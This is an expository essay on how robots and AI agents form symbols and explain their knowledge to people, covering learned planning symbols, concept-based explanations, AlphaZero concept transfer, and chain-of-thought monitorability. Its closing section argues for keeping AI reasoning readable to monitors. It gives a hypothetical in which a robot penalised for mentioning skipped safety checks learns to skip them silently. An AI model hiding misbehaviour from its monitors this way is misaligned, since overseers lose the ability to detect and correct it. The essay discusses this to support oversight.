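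Suppose the delivery robot has three skills at the office door, and only its distance from the door matters:

| Skill | Where it can start | Where it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the door | Anywhere in the hall | 40 to 60 cm from the door |
| Push through | 20 to 70 cm from the door | In the office |
| Press the door button | 50 to 80 cm from the door | In the same place, with the door open |

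The robot can always do "push through" after "approach", because "push through" can start wherever "approach" ends. It can't always press the button after approaching, because it may stop at 45 cm, which is too close. If its stopping points are spread evenly between 40 and 60 cm, it will be able to press the button half the time. Once the robot has worked this out, it can plan without the distances, using a symbol for "40 to 60 cm from the door" and a rule about which skills can follow.

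Konidaris and colleagues prove a general version of this. A robot can be certain that it can carry out a plan if and only if the next option can start from every state the robot might be in after each option. The robot can therefore judge any plan made of those options if its representation can express these sets of states, and it will misjudge some plans if the representation can't. A second version of the theory uses probabilities instead of sets, so it also handles cases like the button.

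The result assumes the robot already has a set of skills, and it is practical only if those skills are fairly regular. In the simplest case, what the robot can do after a skill doesn't depend on where the skill started. "Walk through the door you are facing" doesn't meet this condition, because different doors lead to different rooms, but a designer or a learning procedure can split it into a separate skill for each door. The robot also needs access to everything relevant. In their experiment with a real robot, Konidaris and colleagues added a simple memory that filled in what the camera couldn't see at the moment, such as the inside of a closed cupboard.

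Their first test was a simulated playroom, where the agent has to switch on music, turn off the light and throw a ball at a bell to make a toy monkey cry out. The agent observes 33 numbers and has 20 options. A standard planner using symbols the researchers had built by hand found the 13-step solution in about 3 milliseconds. A simpler planner that worked directly with the sets of states took about 3 seconds, partly because its search method was cruder.

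When the agent learned the sets from experience, small errors made them useless for this kind of planning. In the table's example, if the robot learns that "push through" can start only within 59 cm of the door, it will reject the plan to approach and push, because it might stop at 60 cm. The probabilistic version keeps the plan but gives it a slightly lower chance of success.

In the second test, an agent learned probabilistic symbols for a computer game from 4,000 uses of randomly chosen skills. To win, it had to fetch a key and bring back some treasure, which takes at least 42 uses of its skills and about 3,800 basic movements. With the learned symbols, a standard planner found a plan in less than a fifth of a second.

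The third test used a two-armed robot that had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The robot couldn't open either one while holding the bottle. A bright lamp inside the cupboard prevented it from seeing the bottle there, and the open cupboard door blocked its access to the lamp's switch. After 167 uses of its skills, which the researchers chose, it had symbols that captured all of this. To move the bottle to the cupboard, it opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, switched off the lamp, opened the cupboard and then went back for the bottle. Planning took 5 milliseconds, but aligning the depth images to determine which symbols were true could take up to 45 seconds. A fault in how the system compressed one image also led the robot to learn, wrongly, that driving to the cupboard has a 4% chance of flipping the switch.

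### Why such symbols may mean nothing to people

The bottle robot's symbols had names like "symbol11". Konidaris and colleagues averaged 200 sample images to find out what each one stood for. They could interpret symbol11 as the absence of an object from the cooler. But there was no symbol for a bottle in the cupboard, because the robot didn't need one. The bottle was always in the cooler, in the robot's hand or in the cupboard, so if it wasn't in the cooler or the hand, it had to be in the cupboard. This inference fails if the bottle can be anywhere else, such as on the floor. A person who asks whether the bottle is in the cupboard is using a concept the robot lacks, even though the robot can fetch the bottle from there.

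The symbols also depend on the robot's skills. Konidaris and colleagues imagine two robots in the same room. One drives to the middle of each wall and needs symbols like "at the left wall". The other follows the walls and stops at corners and doors, so it needs symbols like "in the lower left corner". To a delivery robot that can only push doors, a locked door and a jammed one are the same, but the staff need to know whether to find a key or call a carpenter. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the work by Konidaris and colleagues as an example of symbols that people may not understand. They don't dispute that the symbols are good for planning.

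Konidaris and colleagues point out a further, practical obstacle, which is that a robot in an office building would have to learn about picking up each object in each location separately, although the skill is nearly the same everywhere. With 20 kinds of parcel and 50 rooms, it would have to learn about 1,000 combinations, which a single human concept such as "within reach" could cover.

### Names proposed by a language model

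Language models can suggest which human words might matter for a task. In *VisualPredicator* (2024), a vision-language model proposes a predicate based on what changed when a robot acted, giving its name, the types of object it applies to and a description in English. The system then generates a program that tests whether the predicate is true, and looks for further predicates it can define using existing ones.

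Some of the proposals come from the effects of successful actions, because one action often brings about what another requires. For example, the robot can open a door only if it is unlocked, and turning the key unlocks it. This method misses conditions that no action changes, such as what an object is made of. Asking the model to compare cases where an action worked with cases where it failed might reveal these conditions, but the vision-language models of the time often couldn't tell such cases apart, especially in scenes unlike their training images. Newer models may do better.

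*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses the language model to avoid most of the labelling by hand. The model roughly predicts which predicates each action will change, and the system uses these predictions to label demonstrations for training neural classifiers. For example, if the model predicts that opening a door makes Open(door) true, the system can label images from before the action as false and those from after it as true. If the door stuck during a demonstration, some of these labels will be wrong. The robot can also run the classifiers while carrying out a plan to check whether it needs to replan.

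To plan with such predicates, the robot needs to know how its actions change them. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) describes a system that learns this as action schemas like those in the previous section, each tied to one of the robot's skills. The system first evaluates every predicate in the current situation, using images for some and known properties of the objects for others. It then plans with the results, and a separate learned component suggests details such as exactly where to grip.

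A robot can test a proposed predicate by whether it improves predictions. Suppose it has pushed doors 100 times and 50 of them opened. If it forecasts 50% every time, its Brier score is 0.25. Now the model proposes two predicates:

| Proposed predicate | Opened when true | Opened when false | Brier score using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HandleDown | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.09 |
| PosterOnDoor | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.25 |

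Lower scores are better, so the robot should keep HandleDown and drop PosterOnDoor. It should also check the result on pushes it didn't use for choosing, because a model can propose many predicates and some may fit by chance. If the robot tries 1,000 predicates that are no better than coin flips on only ten pushes, there is a 62% chance that at least one matches all ten results.

Prediction tests a predicate's classifier but not its name. If the language model had called the first predicate Unlocked while its classifier still detected the handle's position, the score would have been just as good. The staff would read that a door was unlocked when the robot knew only that its handle was down. Someone still has to check that the predicate matches how people use the word, as with a classifier trained on labels.

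The test can also discard concepts that matter only to people. A meeting in the office doesn't affect whether the door opens, so MeetingInProgress would score no better than PosterOnDoor. Yet the robot can't follow the manager's rule without that concept. The robot would keep it only if it also had to predict something that meetings affect, such as whether somebody complains, or if the developers added the concept by hand.

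### Turning a forecast into the word "doorway"

A robot that has learned forecasts can also produce a symbol by setting a threshold. Suppose it asserts Doorway whenever its predicted chance of getting through a place exceeds 0.9:

| Place | Predicted chance of getting through | Doorway asserted? |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.99 | Yes |
| d2 | 0.91 | Yes |
| d3 | 0.89 | No |
| A solid wall | 0.01 | No |

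The symbol no longer distinguishes d1 from d2, or d3 from a solid wall, but it does distinguish d2 from d3, which are almost the same.

A planner that uses only the symbols then makes bad choices. Suppose one route to the lab goes through five places like d2 and another goes through d3 alone. The planner treats the first route as certain and the second as impossible. If the five chances are independent, the first route works about 62% of the time (0.91⁵), while the second works 89% of the time. If all five doors lock together at night, the first route works more than 62% of the time, but still no more than 91%. And if d3 is the only way to the lab, the planner will find no way to get there.

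Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would let the planner use d3, but the planner would then also treat a route through five places at 0.81 each as certain, even though it would work only 35% of the time. Keeping the number with the symbol solves this, because the planner can then multiply the chances along each route. The probabilistic version of the method by Konidaris and colleagues keeps these numbers. In the treasure game, though, the agent discarded rules for actions it expected to be possible less than 5% of the time, and treated those above 95% as certain. This simplifies planning and does little harm in a short plan. But in the worst case, the planner would treat a 42-step plan as certain when each step was just over 95% likely to be possible and the whole plan had only about a 12% chance of being completed.

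A threshold also causes trouble when a prediction stays close to it. If the prediction for d2 varies between 0.89 and 0.91 as the robot approaches, the symbol will appear and disappear, and the robot may keep changing its route. Using two thresholds helps. For example, the robot could assert the symbol when the prediction rises above 0.9 and withdraw it only when the prediction falls below 0.8.

"Doorway" is still the wrong name for this forecast, since an open stretch of hall would pass the test and a locked door would fail it. Using two symbols makes more sense, with Passable for the forecast and Doorway for a classifier trained on people's labels. The planner can use Passable, with its probability, and the robot can use Doorway when it talks to the staff. If the robot detects a doorway but predicts only a 5% chance of getting through, the door is probably locked or blocked, or the classifier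 has made a mistake. The robot can report this or look from another angle while still calling it a doorway.

### Whether text alone can ground a word

A language model that proposes the predicate Unlocked has learned the word largely from text. Researchers disagree about whether such words mean anything to the model.

A model can learn from text that two words have similar meanings without learning what either of them means, as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* points out. This is the best argument against relying on text alone to give symbols meaning. From the way people write, a model can work out that "door" is closer to "gate" than to "soup". But this is only a fact about the words, and a person learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary could discover similar facts. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that a system doesn't represent the meanings of its symbols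 if it only connects them to one another statistically, even when its answers look right. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also holds that text, like symbols, is ungrounded, and that words like "chair" get their grounding from the senses.

Harnad was writing about symbolic AI, but his dictionary example also seems to apply to a language model trained only on text, because the model gets nothing except more words. Language models are neural networks, which he thought could help to solve the problem, but he had in mind networks that learn from sensory input.

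*Meaning and understanding in large language models* suggests that a symbol's meaning may well be grounded in other symbols. This is more plausible for a trillion words of text than for a dictionary, because how people use words reflects what they do with things. People write about eating tomatoes and opening doors, but hardly ever about eating doors.

*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) describes an experiment that gives some evidence of how much information these patterns contain. The researchers represented each noun by how often it occurred with each of 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "run", in a trillion words of text. They trained a model to predict from these 25 numbers the brain scan of a person thinking of the noun. Given two new nouns and their scans, the model matched them correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Thinking of a tomato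 activates areas of the brain involved in taste and in planning to grasp things, so the text must contain information about how people sense and handle what the nouns refer to.

But the model had also trained on brain scans for other nouns. The text supplied the relations between words, and the scans connected some of those words to something outside the text. The model could then extend the connection to new words. This resembles Harnad's codebreaker, who can make sense of an unknown script with help from a language they already know. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model trained on text needs few outside connections to ground many words, but not that it needs none.

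Silver and Mitchell also report that the English word "house", the Portuguese word "casa" and a picture of a house all produce nearly the same brain activity. Most of that activity seems to represent the concept rather than the word. They conclude that symbols are mainly tools for communication, which people also use to describe and guide their own thinking. If they are right, a robot could treat "doorway" as a label for something it has learned mostly in other ways.

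The objection about text is weaker against models that also learn from images, and weaker still when a robot connects their words to its own sensing and acting. Developers can test that connection by hanging a curtain across a doorway, painting a fake doorway on a wall or locking a door, then checking whether the robot's use of "doorway" and "locked" changes as a person's would. A text-only model can supply the fact that fire doors are heavy and usually close by themselves, but finding out whether d1 is a fire door requires a picture, a description from someone who has seen it, or the result of pushing it.

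## Explaining what the agent knows and testing whether people understand

A robot can use the word "doorway" just as people do and still puzzle the staff by driving past an open door. The staff will want to know why, but a robot that stores its knowledge as learned forecasts has no sentence to show them as an explanation.

### What people can read off a forecast

An engineer can tell what a forecast is about from its cumulant, policy and discount, but not why the predicted chance of a bump is 5% rather than 30%. To find that out, the engineer has to look at how the robot computes the number.

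A forecast is sometimes easy to explain. Suppose it is 0.6 minus 0.2 for every metre of clear space ahead. With 2.75 metres clear, the forecast is 0.05, and one metre less would raise it to 0.25. In *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, Kearney and colleagues count such a forecast as interpretable because each weight multiplies a sensor reading directly. But most robots apply the weights to features instead, often thousands of them. An engineer could list the 200 features that are currently on, but the list explains very little if each feature adds or subtracts only a few thousandths. If a neural network has learned the features, they may not have descriptions.

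A prediction's settings are harder to read when it is about another prediction. Ring's "distance to a wall" depends on a prediction about having something close at the side, which depends on further predictions about touch. The engineer has to trace the whole chain to find out what the distance prediction is about.

Kearney and colleagues see an advantage in the robot being able to learn each GVF separately. People can then examine the GVFs one at a time, whereas they often have to assess as a whole a world model made from a single neural network. This helps with a bump forecast, but less with layered predictions, where a fault in one can cause errors in the rest.

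### Assessing a prediction and communicating it

Kearney and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. In introspective explanation, the agent analyzes its own internal signals to decide whether a prediction is good enough to act on. In exteroceptive explanation, it communicates those signals to people or other agents. They argue that an agent needs introspective explanation before it can justify its decisions to anyone else.

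An agent usually has the data for such an assessment but doesn't use it. It corrects its weights after each error, then chooses its next action without considering the error. If the robot also kept the measures of variance and surprise described earlier, it could slow down when its bump forecast had recently been unreliable. Variance alone can't distinguish a prediction the robot has only just started to learn from one it will never learn well, so Kearney and colleagues suggest also tracking how far learning has progressed. They add that the step sizes an agent learns can reveal a broken sensor.

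This is an explanation only in a loose sense, because the robot would know how far to trust the 5% but could not give a reason for that figure. The assessment is still worth communicating, because staff who see "5%, but unreliable today" will treat the forecast differently from a plain "5%".

An agent can communicate by acting. If the robot always brakes when its bump forecast exceeds 50%, people who know the rule can infer from the braking that the forecast is above 50%. Kearney and colleagues call such fixed responses explainable for this reason, but warn that many causes can produce the same behaviour. A robot that stops in the hall may expect a bump, have a low battery or be waiting for someone to pass, and people need to see more than the action to tell which.

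### Feeling and hearing a machine's predictions

Several experiments gave people direct access to a machine's predictions. Most involved artificial limbs, because someone wearing a robotic arm has to coordinate with it from moment to moment. The user typically controls one joint at a time and sends a signal to switch from, say, the elbow to the wrist. Edwards and colleagues (2016) built arms that learned to predict which joint the user would want next. One version suggested a joint, and another switched automatically.

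*Communicative capital* (Mathewson, Parker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the suggestions reduced the time people took to finish a task and the number of switches they needed. But Kearney and colleagues report that users consistently distrusted the systems when they couldn't see the predictions behind the arm's decisions. When users could see the raw predictions, they could understand them and use them to make good decisions.

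Trust may come from familiarity as well as from seeing the predictions. Mathewson and colleagues report that users came to trust the arm more as they grew familiar with the task and with how the arm learned. People seemed to monitor the arm less in parts of the task where its predictions were almost always right. Monitoring it less is sensible as long as they can tell where those parts end.

Parker and colleagues tested feedback more directly. The user wore a robotic third arm and had to move it about a confined space, getting as close as possible to the walls without touching them. A blindfold and noise-cancelling headphones made sure that all information about the walls came from the arm. The experiment compared three conditions:

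- The user got no feedback.
- The user got feedback when the arm touched a wall.
- The user got feedback in proportion to a learned prediction of impact, which the arm delivered as vibration.

The motors draw more current when the arm pushes against a wall, so the team used current as a measure of collisions. Predictive feedback reduced the current significantly. This is good evidence that a person can use a raw prediction without any words. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because the user needed to know only that stronger vibration meant "slow down", and because a warning before contact has an obvious advantage over a signal on contact.

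In a third experiment, by Pilarski and colleagues, people foraged for objects in virtual reality while sounds indicated the machine's prediction of each object's value. They did better with the sounds than without them.

All this evidence is thin. Neither review reports how many people took part, and both describe the gains mainly in words. One of the 2016 papers on the switching arm is described in its title as a case series, a report on a few individuals. The reviews also share authors with the experiments, so neither is an independent assessment of the results. The experiments do show that the approach can work, at least for a few users with a narrow task and some practice.

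### Why raw signals stop working

The vibrating arm communicated one number, and the user could do only one useful thing in response. A delivery robot would need more numbers to justify a route. The robot in the earlier planning example chose between the door and the side corridor by comparing how long each option would take and how often it would work, so explaining a route with ten such choices would require dozens of numbers. The Critterbot, which updates 2,160 predictions ten times a second, would produce 21,600 numbers a second, too many to make intelligible through vibrations and sounds.

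Kambhampati and colleagues argue that exchanging only raw signals overloads people in complex tasks, and they suggest that this load may have led people to develop symbolic language. They also point out that people invent terms even for mostly physical skills, such as names for basketball moves. This example shows that names are useful alongside demonstrations, but nobody learns to play basketball from the names alone.

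Mathewson and colleagues, who favour learned signals, acknowledge a related drawback. The more an assistive machine adapts and pursues its own goals, the more mental effort it takes to use, because the user has to keep track of the machine as well as the task. Much of this effort comes from the machine's changing behaviour and would remain even if the machine described itself in words.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that an explanation has to fit what the listener already believes. They distinguish the model that drives the agent from the person's model of the agent, and treat explanation as a way to correct the latter. Suppose the manager knows that the office door is locked but thinks the robot carries a key. The robot can correct her mistake by saying "I have no key", but not by saying "The door is locked", which she already knows. The robot's forecasts would show a low chance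 of getting through whichever fact she was missing, so she would have to guess the reason.

The two camps disagree less than it seems. Kambhampati and colleagues want a symbolic interface in addition to other channels, so they needn't object to a vibrating arm. A spoken warning would probably come too late for someone about to hit a wall. But there is time to answer a question like "why didn't you use the office door?" in a sentence, and the answer depends on a condition people already have a word for.

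### Finding the missing condition

If the agent plans with something no person can read, it still needs a way to produce that sentence. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that treats the agent's model as a black box. It only requires putting the model in various situations, trying actions and observing the results. The user supplies a list of concepts, and a classifier for each one detects whether it is true in a given situation.

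The explanation starts when the user proposes a different plan. The system runs that plan in the agent's model to see whether it fails or works but is worse than the agent's plan, and then looks for a reason it can express in the user's concepts.

Suppose the manager asks late in the evening why the robot didn't push through the office door. In the robot's model, the push fails. Three of her concepts are false at that moment, because the door isn't unlocked, the lights aren't on and the receptionist isn't in. Any of these might be the condition that the push needs, so the system samples similar situations in which the push succeeds:

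1. In one of them the lights are off. Pushing therefore doesn't require the lights, and the system drops that concept.
2. In another the receptionist is out, so the system drops that one too.
3. The door is unlocked in every situation where the push works, so "unlocked" stays on the list.

The system then reports that the push would fail because the door is not unlocked. If it had dropped all three concepts, it would have reported that the vocabulary was incomplete.

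As with the missing concept of a meeting, a wrong concept can survive this procedure. If the door was always unlocked during the day, and the manager's list contained "daytime" but not "unlocked", the system would give the time of day as the explanation. Sampling only situations near those in the two plans makes this error more likely, because fewer things vary among them. Sreedharan and colleagues sample this way because they want a small model that is accurate for the question at hand, not a symbolic copy of everything the agent knows.

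When the user's plan would work but be less efficient than the system's own, the system searches for a lower limit on the resources it needs, such as time. Suppose the robot's route takes 60 seconds and the manager suggests going through the kitchen. The system samples crossings of the kitchen with a wet floor and finds that the fastest takes 50 seconds. The last stretch to the desk takes 20, so her route takes at least 70 seconds. The system can then explain that "crossing the kitchen takes at least 50 seconds when the floor is wet" without needing the exact time. It tries to use as few concepts as possible, on the assumption that people prefer explanations that include only what matters.

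### How sure the system is of its explanation

Users choose the concepts, so an explanation can easily confirm what they already believed. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each explanation, which accounts for classifier errors and the small number of samples.

The calculation depends on how common a concept is. Suppose the system has perfect classifiers, starts out 50% sure that a push needs the door to be unlocked, and samples ten successful pushes, all with the door unlocked. The probability rises to 99.9% if half of all sampled situations have an unlocked door, because ten in a row would be an unlikely coincidence. It rises only to 63% if 95% of them do, because ten in a row would be expected anyway. The system can present the explanation only when the probability is above a chosen threshold.

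The researchers tested the method on two games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a character climbs ladders and avoids a skull to reach a key. A typical explanation was that moving left failed because the skull was on the left. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The researchers added either a switch that the player had to turn on first or squares from which pushing cost ten times as much. The system found the right condition or cost every time. For one failed plan in Montezuma's Revenge, the probability it gave the correct explanation reached only about 51%, because the concept in that explanation was true in most situations. Even so, it had eliminated every other concept after about 100 samples.

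The test conditions favoured the method. The classifiers were right more than 99% of the time, which is realistic for a simple game screen but not for a robot's camera in a dim hall. The games were also deterministic, so an action that failed once in a given situation would always fail there. The search would be harder if, for example, a door stuck one time in ten, although Sreedharan and colleagues expect the method to extend to such cases.

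This kind of explanation describes what the agent's model implies about the user's plan. If a locksmith removed the office door's lock this morning but the robot's model still has the door locked, the robot correctly reports a false belief when it says "the door is not unlocked." That report can be more useful to the manager than a true statement about the door, because she learns what to correct in the model.

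### What the explanations did for students

Sreedharan and colleagues ran two user studies with 100 graduate students in total. In the first, each student compared two explanations of why a plan failed or cost too much. One named the missing condition or the concept behind the extra cost. The other was shorter and only identified the failed action or listed each action's cost. Of the 20 students who saw plans that failed, 19 preferred the explanation with the condition, and of the 20 who saw plans that cost too much, 16 preferred the one with the concept. On average, the two groups rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively.

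In the second study, 60 students played the version of Sokoban with the switch. They had three minutes and could earn a bonus for finishing fastest. If they tried to push the box before turning on the switch, the game showed an explanation and started again. For one group, the explanation stated the missing condition in words. The other group saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on. The highlighted area always included the switch.

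| Explanation | Students counted | Average time | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The students who read the condition finished in a third of the time. This is direct evidence for the view of Kambhampati and colleagues, several of whom worked on the study, that people struggle to extract an explicit rule from a highlighted image. But the comparison is a little unfair to images, because the sentence stated the rule of the puzzle while the map showed only where to look. The researchers also left out 12 students who didn't report looking at the explanation. If students were more likely to ignore the maps, these exclusions would have removed different kinds of people from the two groups.

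The study also doesn't compare words with the kind of signal that helped users of artificial limbs, a vibration that indicated what was about to happen. A saliency map shows what influences a decision instead. Anyone choosing between words and raw predictions for a delivery robot would have to compare words with a predictive signal like the vibration.

### Chess ideas without a name

The method for missing conditions works only if people have a word for the condition. A capable agent may know things that don't correspond to any human concept. The best-studied case is chess, which DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any person.

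*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the network that were unfamiliar to people and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

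They represent a concept as a direction in the network's activity, which is a list of weights that gives each chess position a score. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a direction on which the preferred one scored at least as high at every step:

> v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

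Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred continuation, z⁻ is its activity along a worse one, and v is the direction. Among the directions that satisfied the inequality, they chose one with few large weights, to leave out anything irrelevant. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

This produces many candidates, and some are already well known or apply to only one position. The team therefore used two filters. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The team trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept should help the pupil more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.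 The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its direction more closely than patterns from human games could. It removed 27% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 of the original candidates passed both filters.

In one of the resulting puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The seemingly minor pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Another puzzle for the same concept involves different pieces and a different sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but they admit that this description may be incomplete.

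### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to find the best moves by themselves, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. No one named or described the concepts to them.

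| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues calculate that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant. A cruder check is less decisive. If each of the ten concepts whose score changed had been equally likely to go up or down, at least eight would have gone up about 5% of the time.

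The bigger weakness is that no comparison group of grandmasters studied a random selection of AlphaZero's moves, although the team did train the pupil program on random positions for comparison. The grandmasters' improvement may therefore partly reflect a general lesson such as "look for the move that seems unnatural". Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who routinely look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

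If the result holds up, people can learn something from an agent that neither side can put into words. This complicates the choice between readable symbols and raw signals. The researchers gave the grandmasters a few examples selected because they shared one idea, rather than a definition or a stream of numbers. The grandmasters also had extensive chess knowledge to help them interpret the examples, and they were scored on how often they agreed with a program that plays better than they do. Office staff would be less well placed to learn some unnamed pattern that the robot had found in how doors behave. Schut and colleagues expect that people with less expertise may need other methods of teaching.

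### Asking people to predict the agent

The studies in this section measured different things, and only some of them tested whether people understood the agent. Users of the artificial arm reported their trust, students chose the explanation they preferred, other students solved a puzzle, and grandmasters tried to find AlphaZero's move.

Preference is the weakest measure, because people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing. Suppose that over 100 mornings the robot uses the office door 80 times and takes the side corridor 20 times. The developers give one group of staff explanation A, "the robot picks the best route for each delivery". Another group gets explanation B, "the robot takes the corridor if the door failed to open on its last two tries". Everyone then sees what happened before each delivery and predicts the route. The results might look like this:

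| | Rating out of 5 | Right when it used the door | Right when it took the corridor | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 4.6 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Explanation B | 3.1 | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92% |

Staff prefer A, but it has taught them only to expect the usual route. This is only partly visible in the overall scores, because anyone who always answers "it will use the door" is right 80% of the time. The developers should report the unusual cases separately and include a group that gets no explanation. If that group also scores 80%, A did not help staff predict what the agent will do.

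Solving the task is a better measure than preference, but it tests knowledge of the task and not of the agent. When the agent is wrong about the task, a person can solve it and still mispredict what the agent will do. For example, a member of staff who knows that the office door only sticks would make the delivery quickly by pushing twice, and would wrongly predict that the robot with the false note that the door is always locked will do the same. The Sokoban study couldn't have detected such a misunderstanding, because the agent's knowledge of the switch was correct. The chess study comes closer to testing knowledge of the agent, since it counted a puzzle as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. But the grandmasters were looking for the best move, and a program that strong will usually play it.

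Mathewson and colleagues report that users of the arm that switched joints by itself often began to move the next joint before they heard the sound that announced the switch, which is some evidence that they were really predicting it. Experienced users also behaved in ways that helped the arm learn faster. But these users had practised with the arm, and practice alone can teach people to anticipate a machine. A test of what an explanation contributes therefore has to include situations that nobody has watched the robot handle, such as a delivery when the door is propped open.

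People can give their predictions as probabilities, and developers can then score them with the Brier score, as they can the robot's own forecasts. People's confidence matters most when the robot is about to make a mistake, because a supervisor who is certain it will succeed has no reason to step in.

Finally, researchers can ask people to change what the robot does. For example, they could tell staff that it must start using the office door again and ask them what they would do. Someone who has only learned to expect the detour may call a locksmith, but someone who understands the reason for it will delete the note.

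## Deciding whether an agent should reason in human language

Anyone in the office can delete the false note about the locked door because it is a line of text in a file. If a language model runs the robot, it may also write out several paragraphs of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each delivery, and the staff can read those too. Developers could instead have the model do more of its reasoning in its internal states, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. That may make the robot faster or cheaper to run, but the staff would see less of how it reaches its decisions.

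### Why a model writes anything down

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes lists of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The number of layers limits how much the model can work out in a single pass. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) calls this limit the model's depth. To work out more, the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in.

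Suppose planning a delivery round takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, and the model can do 100 in a pass. It needs at least ten passes, and only the text carries a result from the end of one pass to the start of the next. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work for the general claim that the text is a necessary part of the computation when a task is hard enough. But if the round takes only 80 steps, the model can plan it without writing anything, so any text it does write may not have helped.

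Some newer models can reason for longer without writing. A looped Transformer sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block, without producing text in between (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*). If the model in the example used its layers twice per token, it could do 200 steps in a pass and would need only five passes. Researchers sometimes call the numbers that a model reasons with in this way "neuralese".

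### Silver and Sutton's argument

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that a language model can in principle carry out any computation, because it can keep adding tokens to its own input and use them as memory. But they think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for computation. They expect a system that learns how to think from experience could find a more efficient one, which might be symbolic or use continuous numbers.

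A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most about 17 bits of information. An internal state made of 4,000 numbers, with 16 bits each, can hold up to 64,000 bits, though the model may use only a small part of that capacity, and most of what it stores may be irrelevant to the problem. The calculation shows that a token can carry far less information than an internal state can hold, but it doesn't show how much better a model would reason without text, and Silver and Sutton don't measure that either.

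"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, as its main example of non-human reasoning. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another hundred million by interacting with a formal proving system. According to the paper, it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. This is good evidence that a system can get beyond its human data through experience, but weaker evidence against readable symbols, because a formal proof consists of symbols that a program can check and a trained person can follow.

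Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent has to test its reasoning against the world. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, so an agent that only imitates human reasoning will inherit its mistakes. They propose that the agent predict the consequences of its actions with a world model, which it keeps correcting. Language can still be part of this process, they say, since a language model could choose actions during planning or simulate their consequences.

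The argument for testing is strong, but it applies equally to any medium. The physicists who went beyond Newton wrote their hypotheses in words and equations that colleagues could read, and still used experiments to correct them. The robot can write "the office door is locked after eight", push the door at nine and cross the sentence out if it opens. If it reasoned in unreadable numbers, it would still keep its mistake if it never pushed the door. Only the argument about efficiency is a reason to give up human language.

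Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They hope for other safeguards, such as an agent that recognises when its behaviour worries people and adapts. But that safeguard works only once people see that something is wrong, while a monitor that reads the robot's plan may be able to stop the robot before it moves.

### The case for keeping reasoning readable

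Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for preserving the opportunity to monitor systems that reason in human language, since people or other programs can search the text for an intention to misbehave. They acknowledge that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known method of oversight, and recommend using it alongside those methods. They also warn that this opportunity may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The paper's signatories include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

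A developer could lose readable reasoning unintentionally, either by adopting an architecture that does more of the work internally or by changing what training rewards. Suppose the robot's developers penalise it whenever its text mentions skipping a safety check. It might learn to do the check, or to skip it without saying so. The developers would see fewer warnings either way.

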